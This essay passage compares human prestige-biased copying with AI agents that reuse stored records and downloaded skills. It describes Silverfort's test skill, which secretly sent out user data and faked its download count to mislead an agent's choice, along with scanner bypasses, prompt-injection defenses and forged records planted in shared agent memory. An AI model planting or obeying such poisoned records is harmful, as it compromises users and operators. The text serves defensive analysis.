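Silverfort's *Hijacking trust* gives the most detailed account of what happens after someone inflates a count. In March 2026, researchers at this security company tested how far a malicious skill could spread by publishing one that managed Outlook email and calendars. Each time it ran, it secretly sent Silverfort the user's name and network domain. A programming mistake in ClawHub let the researchers raise the skill's download count without passing the usual checks. They requested more than 20,000 false downloads, and within minutes the skill ranked first in its category.

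Over the next six days the skill ran about 3,900 times in more than 50 cities, including at several public companies. This is better evidence than a download count, because each run sent a message to Silverfort's server. But we can't tell from the total how many people used the skill. It could have been 3,900 people who each ran it once, or 65 people who each ran it ten times a day.

Silverfort also didn't publish an identical skill with an accurate count for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 3,900 runs resulted from the false count and how many from the skill's useful description. The music-site experiment made this kind of comparison by assigning false rankings to songs.

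The researchers then asked their own OpenClaw agent to choose a skill for email and calendar tasks. It picked the test skill and cited the skill's high score. ClawHub's search software calculates this score partly from how well a skill matches the request and partly from its downloads. The agent could therefore favour popular skills even if its language model had no preference for popularity.

This is the only case in these reports in which an agent is known to have chosen a source with inflated popularity, and Silverfort describes just one such request. It doesn't say how many of the 3,900 runs involved skills that people picked and how many involved skills that their agents picked. A test that assigned download counts at random would also have to hide the combined score from some agents, to separate the language model's effect on the choice from the search software's.

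### Why a download count resembles prestige

Unlike a success label, which is a claim about a result, a download count shows only how often people or programs fetched a file, and most of them did so before they could know whether it worked. The count is a second-order cue of prestige because it reflects what other copiers did, like the crowd around a hunter.

A download count on ClawHub is a weaker cue than the crowd around an expert. Henrich and Gil-White's learners give an expert time and deference in return for access, while downloading a skill takes a moment and faking a download takes almost no effort. Villagers can also see who is in the crowd and give more weight to people who know about hunting, whereas visitors to ClawHub see a total that counts experts and scripts equally. When a disappointed apprentice leaves, the crowd shrinks, but deleting a useless skill doesn't lower its download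 count.

Even a genuine reputation can mislead if someone else takes it over. Unlike the reputation of a village's best hunter, a developer's online reputation is attached to an account that can be stolen. O'Reilly told 404 Media that an attacker who takes over a trusted developer's account inherits the downloads and goodwill that the developer has built up.

*After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub's growth, found that the most popular 10% of skills had received 47% of all downloads. This concentration doesn't prove that anyone cheated, because in Egozi and Ram's model early luck is enough to give one role model most of the copiers. Once the researchers adjusted for when each skill appeared, download counts did not reliably predict which skills stayed in the library. Staying in the library is only a rough sign of quality, but the result doesn't support the idea that popular skills are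 safer.

### Fake stars on GitHub

GitHub, the main site for sharing open-source software, lets users star a project to show appreciation or save it for later. Developers often look at star counts when choosing software. Records of who starred what and when are public, so researchers can look for cheating across the whole site, which isn't possible with case reports about ClawHub.

He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched 326 million stars for accounts that starred a single project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects within the same short periods. They flagged about 6 million stars from July 2019 to December 2024 as suspected fakes, and identified 18,617 projects that had probably run a campaign to get them.

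Outsiders can't prove that any particular star is fake, and some projects may have been flagged wrongly. But by January 2025, 90% of the flagged projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars. The names of the deleted projects suggest that most were malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools.

Fake stars never made up more than about 1% of all stars in a month, but in July 2024 about 17% of the projects that gained at least 50 stars had run a fake-star campaign. Someone who looked only at projects gaining attention would have encountered these campaigns far more often than the fake stars' share of all stars suggests. Similarly, forged records that resemble common requests are retrieved from an experience store more often than their share of its records suggests.

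In July 2024, He and colleagues found sellers who charged from about ten cents per star, so 1,000 stars could cost about $100.

For longer-lived projects, He et al. could estimate whether fake stars attracted real ones. When a project gained 10% more fake stars in a month, it gained about 0.7% more real stars the next month and 0.3% more the month after. A 10% increase in real stars was followed by about 3.5% more the next month. After two months, earlier fake stars were associated with slightly fewer new real ones. The researchers suggest that the projects lacked other signs of health, such as activity by real contributors. They also warn that the fake stars may not be the cause, because a careless developer might both buy stars and neglect the project.

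This effect is weaker than in the online experiments on people, where much of the false popularity lasted. However, the estimate has little bearing on malware, because most projects with fake-star campaigns were active for less than ten days, and a criminal who steals a password within days doesn't need the project to stay popular for months.

Few of the suspected projects reached a wide audience. Only 78 of the 18,617 appeared in records of GitHub's page of trending projects, although those records cover just five programming languages. Of the software packages linked to suspected projects, 70% had no other package that depended on them. Many developers may have starred or looked at such a project without using it.

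### What the operators changed

In February 2026, OpenClaw began scanning every skill on ClawHub with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware. A language model also reviews what each skill's code does. ClawHub blocks skills the scan rates malicious, warns about suspicious ones, and rescans daily. OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet", because a skill can lead an agent into harm through ordinary sentences that match no known virus. OpenClaw also brought in O'Reilly as its lead security adviser.

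The publisher of a malicious skill can return after the skill is removed. Snyk found a renamed copy of the skill with 7,743 downloads on the same day that ClawHub took down the original. A new listing has to build up its download count again, which is an obstacle only if the count is hard to fake. In March, ClawHub took less than 24 hours to fix the flaw that Silverfort had exploited.

Some malicious skills still got through the scans. Between February and May, Unit 42 found five that ClawHub had not blocked. One posed as an adviser on banks and investments, and sent users to links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched its product list from an outside server each time it ran, so the publisher could change the recommendations after the skill had passed the scan. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts. On 1 June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen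 skills.

Independent tests also found weaknesses in scanners. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) reports several ways to bypass a scanner made by Cisco. The researchers then submitted improvements to the scanner. *After the Party* compared three scanners on 61,990 skills and found that they disagreed about 23,702 of them, or 38%.

Microsoft filters known attack patterns out of prompts to its Copilot assistant, tries to separate users' instructions from outside content, and lets users inspect and delete saved memories. It reports that several earlier attacks no longer work. Separating instructions from outside content is harder when someone clicks a "Summarize with AI" button, because text from the company behind the button appears in the box where the user normally types.

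Scanning a skill and fixing a counter don't make popularity a better guide to quality. For GitHub, He and colleagues suggest giving more weight to stars from active users, or measuring how many other projects rely on a piece of software. A forger would then need accounts with a convincing history, or real developers willing to build on the project. Measuring continued use would also come closer to measuring success, since developers have a reason to stop using software that fails.

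## Where the comparison holds and where it breaks down

In the philosopher Mary Hesse's account of scientific analogy, two things share some features, differ in others, and have further features that nobody yet knows whether they share. Scientists use the known shared features to make predictions about the unknown ones. For example, someone who knows that useless habits spread when people copy good hunters might predict that useless steps also spread when agents copy successful records.

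Counting shared features is a poor way to judge such a prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* gives the example of swans that match in colour and line segments that match in length. In both cases, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody would expect line segments of equal length to do so, because this shared property is not what makes swans gather.

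Hesse therefore required some observable similarity and a causal connection between the shared features and the predicted feature. She also rejected an analogy once scientists found an essential difference between the things compared. For example, scientists used the flow of fluids to develop a theory of heat conduction, but later discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved.

These conditions can be too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because lightning resembled laboratory electricity in twelve ways. He was right, although he knew of no causal link between those twelve features and the attraction to points. The prediction also affects which differences are essential. The philosopher Paul Bartha suggests starting with the explanation in the familiar case, then asking whether any known difference in the new case would keep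 it from applying there. He calls such a difference a critical disanalogy.

By Bartha's test, each prediction about agents needs its own check.

| Prediction about agents | Why it holds for people | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Copying recorded successes helps | The indicator goes with what works | Labels that have little to do with what works |
| Useless steps spread with useful ones | Learners can't tell which part of a routine matters | An agent that can tell |
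| Groups stop finding better methods | Copiers rely on others to explore | Another source of new methods |
| Popular sources attract more copiers | Learners treat deference as a sign of skill | An agent that sees no crowd |
| Forgers fake success | Faking costs less than it earns | Labels that are expensive to fake |

### What people and agents share

The comparison is best supported where experimenters changed a shared feature and the outcome changed with it. When Xiong and colleagues made success labels more accurate, their agents solved more tasks, which is the kind of causal evidence Hesse asked for. The label is therefore an indicator in the same sense as a hunter's catch, at least in stores that use the label to decide which records to keep.

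Agents also copy routines without knowing which part matters. They have picked up both outdated field names and the habit of checking their work from old records. However, a language model has read a great deal about common tasks, so it can recognise some useless steps, while an apprentice wondering about the third feather has no such background. In Wang and colleagues' tests, odd solutions alone seldom misled an agent doing school maths. Useless steps are probably more likely to spread when the task is unfamiliar.

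The evidence about people is also mixed. Children copied unnecessary actions as readily from ordinary adults as from favoured ones. If adults do the same, copying whole routines is a feature of imitation in general, and success only affects whom people imitate.

People and AI agents that copy others both depend on someone to explore. Training supplies agents with methods that no one in the group has tried, but someone still has to explore to find out that a website changed last week, or which of 25 unfamiliar options gives the highest reward. In the bandit experiment, groups of agents that could copy each other tried fewer options.

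### Choosing records by similarity

Boyd and Richerson's learners give more weight to more successful hunters. By contrast, an agent in the basic cycle uses success only to decide which records to store, then retrieves them by similarity. On a strict reading, such an agent isn't success-biased, because it never prefers a more successful record to a less successful one.

But filtering records at the entrance is also a form of selection. The covariance rule works for any weights, including a weight of 1 for records that the store admits and 0 for those it rejects. Suppose that half of an agent's runs drop incomplete rows from a table, and that a judge approves 80% of those runs and 60% of the others. The average weight is 0.7, so the share of stored records that drop rows is

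0.5 × 0.8 / 0.7 = 57%.

Dropping rows has become more common because it was correlated with success. If the store had included every finished run, all the weights would have been equal and the share would have stayed at 50%. An agent with a store like that copies its past without any success bias.

Retrieval then adds a second set of weights. Suppose the row-dropping records come from common kinds of request, so the agent retrieves each of them three times as often as the others. Their share of what the agent copies rises from 57% to 80%, for reasons unrelated to success. A human equivalent would be an apprentice who copies whichever competent hunter hunts the same animal as the apprentice.

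This difference changes the prediction but doesn't rule out the comparison. The procedures that spread furthest through an experience store should be acceptable ones attached to common requests, not necessarily the best ones. Developers could bring agents closer to Boyd and Richerson's model by ranking records by score as well as similarity, but then records that scored high by luck would have more influence.

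In their simulations of people sharing a resource, Gupta and colleagues tested simple rule-based agents as well as language-model agents. The rule-based agents copied the settings of agents that earned more, with small random changes. This success bias was built in, whereas the language-model agents chose how to respond to others' results.

### Copying without a crowd

The term "prestige" fits poorly when an agent reads only its own records. In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, learners defer to experts in exchange for the chance to watch them, and newcomers use that deference to decide whom to copy. An agent doesn't have to defer to anyone to read its own records, and it doesn't see anyone else reading them. A count of how often it has retrieved a record is a poor substitute for that deference, because the count mostly reflects how common that kind of task is.

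The comparison is more likely to hold when many agents read the same material. In May and June 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a small public wiki, and used it to help each other with a series of timed questions. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) analysed the complete record of edits and reconstructed what each agent could have seen before it wrote.

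Agents mostly found pages through a list of recent edits. Among pages with similar numbers of previous writers, agents were about eight times as likely to choose a page that accounted for ten of the last 100 edits as one that accounted for a single edit. Among pages with similar visibility, having a few previous writers roughly doubled a page's chance of being chosen, but additional writers, up to fifty, made no further difference.

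De Marzo and colleagues then simulated agents that either created a page or picked one at random from the last 100 edits. The agents knew nothing about a page's quality or its writers' standing. Yet 2.8% of their pages attracted at least 20 writers, close to the 3.1% on the real wiki. Each edit put a page back at the top of the list, where the next agent was likely to find it. So the fact that many agents use a source is not evidence that any of them judged it to be good.

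However, the wiki was a weak test of prestige bias because it displayed no scores or reputations. A simulation can also match the overall pattern even if some agents judged quality. The logs don't record what agents read, so the researchers could only show that recent visibility predicted the agents' choices.

Language models can respond to prestige when they see it. *Prestige over merit* (2025) reports that models simulating peer review of scientific papers penalised low prestige, even though the papers' content was identical. An agent might therefore favour a famous author's records if its store displayed names. The word "prestige" fits a public library of skills with download counts much better than it fits one agent's private store.

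### Meat and labels

A hunter's catch is informative about his success because it is hard to fake, since he has to bring home an animal. A forger can fake an agent's success by writing a single word, which looks like a critical difference between the two cases.

But people also follow signs of success that someone has paid for. Cofnas (2018), in *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*, discusses the basketball player Michael Jordan, whom the Sara Lee Corporation paid to endorse Hanes underwear. Richerson and Boyd had used Jordan as an example of prestige bias, because men copied both his shaved head and his choice of underwear. Cofnas argues that the men who shaved their heads were freely following someone they admired, while those who bought the underwear had probably been manipulated.

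Jordan's success was real, and the company paid only to associate its product with him. The closest equivalent in an experience store is a working procedure to which someone has added a harmful step. In an invented record, even the success is made up.

People can also overrate someone when nobody has faked evidence of that person's success. Sperber (2010), in *The Guru Effect*, argues that readers often think an admired thinker's obscure writing is profound because they have failed to understand it. When many readers do this, their admiration may keep growing well beyond what the writing deserves.

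The main difference between a person's prestige and a procedure's success label is how hard each is to get, and this difference shrinks if a procedure has to pass a real test to get its label. If anyone can write the label, the agent is worse off than a newcomer in a village, who can at least see the meat a hunter brings back.

### Where the copying habits came from

Henrich and Gil-White argue that natural selection favoured people who copied skilled role models. If they are right, this habit must have helped people on average in the past, which is a reason to expect it to help now. Agents have no such history. Their designers chose the rules for storing and retrieving records, and training gave the language model its tendency to imitate examples.

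Training may also pass on human habits whether or not they help. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) suggests that language models acquire biases by imitating the human behaviour described in their training text, even when the text calls that behaviour a mistake. On this view, a psychology paper about people who wrongly follow the crowd could make a model more likely to follow the crowd. An agent could then look prestige-biased even if copying prestigious sources had never helped it.

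Developers abandon agents that perform badly. This is a kind of selection, but it favours whatever the developers measure. In one simulated market that charged agents for every token, copying the most profitable agents made the group much less accurate.

This difference removes one reason to expect copying to help agents. It doesn't affect the predictions about which steps spread, because the covariance rule applies to any copier, regardless of where its habits came from.

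*A Generative Model of Conspicuous Consumption and Status Signaling* (2026) uses language-model agents to simulate the theory that people imitate everything a prestigious person does, including arbitrary fashions. The agents' memories of what others have done influence their next decisions, an effect the paper calls the "weight of precedent". This resembles what happens when an agent retrieves old records. But the simulated agents stand in for people, so the paper relies on the similarity between human and machine copying instead of testing it.

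### One store, many agents

A forged record in a shared store can reach every agent at once, whereas a false belief about hunting has to spread through a village from person to person, and some people will remember doing things differently. De Marzo and colleagues point out that the wiki agents had no older members who remembered an earlier convention, so whoever wrote first could steer those who came later.

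The wiki also provides evidence about what kinds of content are easiest to plant. De Marzo and colleagues looked at pairs of competing forms, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth question. If a share ρ of the examples on a page used form A, the probability that the next agent used A was approximately

μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B)ρ.

μ_A is the chance that an agent writes A after seeing only B, and μ_B is the reverse. Their sum measures how strongly the model's own habits override what it sees. The sum averaged 0.09 for names that agents had coined on the wiki and 0.28 for habits such as capitalization and number formats.

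The formula gives a rough idea of how long a planted form would last. Suppose the model's habits favour both forms equally, someone plants A everywhere, and each new group of agents sees only what the previous group wrote. After ten groups, about 69% of agents would still use A if it were a coined name, compared with about 52% if it were a choice of capitalisation. Without any planting, the figure would be 50%. On the real wiki, old pages stayed visible, so a planted form could have lasted longer.

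If what holds for names also holds for procedures, agents will be more likely to follow a forged record about a company's internal software than one about arithmetic, because the model has no habits of its own for using that software. An agent also needs its stored records most for tasks of this kind.

People also learn from shared sources. An error in a textbook can mislead thousands of students, but it spreads more slowly than a bad record in a store that many agents share. A shared store also makes correction faster, since removing one bad record protects every agent that has not yet copied it.

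### Tracing and deleting records

An operator can examine an agent's memory in ways that nobody can examine a hunter's. Neighbours may need hundreds of days to judge a hunter's skill, but an operator can quickly run a doubtful procedure hundreds of times on test tasks. If it fails, the operator can delete it, whereas a person who learns that an admired teacher was a fraud can't simply forget what the teacher taught.

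These advantages depend on how the system keeps its records. Suppose five jobs copy a forged record and are stored as successes, then five more jobs copy each of those and are stored too. The store now holds 31 records of the bad procedure, and deleting the original removes only one. To find the other 30, the operator needs a log of which records each job retrieved. The operator cannot remove skills that users have already downloaded.

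In the models of human copying, learners can't go back and test where a habit came from, but developers can build that ability into agents. This difference counts against applying the more pessimistic human findings to agents, although rerunning a procedure helps only if the test can detect the harm.

### Whether people have a special bias

The comparison would also fail if the theory were wrong about people. In the discussion of Ache hunters on the Cognition and Culture blog, Dan Sperber argued that sensible people would copy those who succeed at a task even without a special bias for doing so. Olivier Morin objected that mathematical models of imitation require each learner to choose one role model, which real people don't have to do. Sperber replied that the theory needs only an average tendency across the population. Morin agreed but said some later models, such as Henrich's explanation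 of how Tasmanians lost some of their technology, do depend on each learner choosing one person.

In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016) accepts "prestige bias" in the sense that people treat prestige as one clue among many, but doubts that prestige triggers a simple rule that makes them ignore better information. For example, someone might follow a friend's advice on pop music but not on hip-hop, because the friend likes all hip-hop. The listener is using prestige, but also knows a good deal about when to trust it.

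Chellappoo (2021) examined two studies cited as evidence of prestige bias and concluded that neither clearly supports it over the simpler idea that people copy whatever helps them reach their goals.

If Morin and Chellappoo are right, agents may fit the stronger theory better than people do. The software places old records in the prompt whether or not the agent needs them, and agents often followed an outdated record even when the current instructions contradicted it. But some models behaved more like Morin's listener by ignoring a lucky success when they could compare it with a long log of results.

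Andrew Buskell, a critic of Morin's book on traditions, argues in *Cultural longevity* that Boyd and Richerson's models require only that learners somehow acquire behaviour reliably, perhaps after several inaccurate attempts, not that they imitate compulsively. Morin replies that Boyd, Richerson and Henrich also make psychological claims, including that people imitate automatically, and that these claims deserve testing in their own right.

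Buskell's argument supports the comparison. If the models don't depend on human psychology, they can apply to any copier that meets their assumptions, including software. Henrich and Boyd's simulation, in which a successful trait spread despite inaccurate copying, supports it in the same way. But Henrich and Boyd assumed a preference for successful people, so their result doesn't show whether that preference is a special bias or ordinary good sense.

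### Rules about who knows

In *Who Knows?*, Heyes suggests that most copying, in people and other animals, doesn't involve any rule in the copier's mind, just as planets move in ellipses without knowing the law that describes their paths. Frog-eating bats, for example, switched to another bat's food source when their own became unreliable. They seemed to follow the rule "copy when dissatisfied", but they may simply have become less attracted to a source that often failed.

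People sometimes do know the rule, as a cook knows to wait until the oil is hot. In one experiment that Heyes describes, people copied popular choices when they could see how well others were doing, and unpopular choices when they could not. Heyes suggests they had learned a rule that majorities know best only when they have seen the results. But participants in Brand and colleagues' quiz tended to favour players with more copiers even when those copiers had known nothing about the players' ability.

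Heyes argues that people learn such rules from each other, which would explain why the rules vary between cultures. Fijians, for example, are less likely than Westerners to seek advice from people with more formal education. *Children transition from simple associations to explicitly reasoned social learning strategies* places the change to explicit rules between ages four and eight, which fits this account. If explicit rules take mental effort, distracting people should make them worse at choosing what to copy, but *Limited evidence for executive function load impairing selective copying* found little sign of this.

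Heyes also claims, more broadly, that imitation itself evolved through competition between cultural groups. Morin objects in *Did social cognition evolve by cultural group selection?* that more recent inventions such as literacy did not spread this way. Their dispute is about the origin of the ability to copy, so it does not settle whether adults use explicit rules.

The basic agent is like one of Heyes's planets, because it appears to follow the rule "copy what worked before", but the rule is in the retrieval software and its designers' minds. Heyes's account also suggests a remedy. A developer can write a rule into the agent's instructions, such as "trust a success label only if a test confirmed the result". The agent would then benefit from other people's experience with bad labels, as human learners do. But a language model may follow such a rule less reliably than a cook follows the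 rule about hot oil.

### Checking what others say

Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have mental mechanisms that protect them from being misinformed by checking both the speaker's reliability and the content of the message. Sperber (2013) adds in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers are honest largely because listeners check.

If people check an indicator before trusting it, models in which learners simply trust it overstate how gullible people are. Human vigilance has limits, as the false popularity on the music site showed, but the human findings can't be applied to agents without asking whether agents check too.

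*Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) found that language models can check evidence but often don't. Six models were shown a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source sometimes supported its figure with an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error dozens of times too small for the sample. When the models reviewed that claim alone, they almost always spotted the error.

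In the chat, the impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. The researchers could read the reasoning of five of the models. Doubts about the impossible margin of error appeared there in only 12% to 29% of cases, and in those cases the models still endorsed the source about half the time or more.

A checklist that named the exact errors to look for gave mixed results. On a scale where 1 means following the source completely, Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, but its reliance on valid ones also fell, from 0.68 to 0.50. Two other models relied on the impossible statistics slightly more with the checklist than without it. These models are several versions old, so newer ones may do better.

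In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in six newer models working as agents. The agents had to find a safe download on dangerous websites, choose a product while avoiding scams, or pick the code that fixed a security flaw. Another model, which had the right answer, gave them advice.

Good advice raised the agents' success rate by about 20 percentage points on average, and malicious advice lowered it by about 41. Yet when the researchers asked the agents to rate the advised action first, the agents rated harmful actions clearly lower than helpful ones. The study used only 24 tasks, and the adviser was a live persuader that could respond to each situation, which a stored record can't do. An agent might therefore resist a bad record more easily than a bad adviser.

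In both experiments, the models could often recognise bad evidence but didn't use that ability when deciding what to do. This weakens the idea that agents simply inherit human gullibility. A "validated" label might influence an agent in the same way as an impossibly precise statistic, but neither experiment tested such a label.

Robinson and colleagues also built software that turns the agent's ratings into decisions by keeping a running estimate of how helpful the adviser is and comparing it with how well the agent could do alone. When the advice was malicious, the agents recovered to about the level they reached without advice, and when it was good, they kept most of the benefit. To use the same method on an experience store, a system would have to know which records came from the same source.
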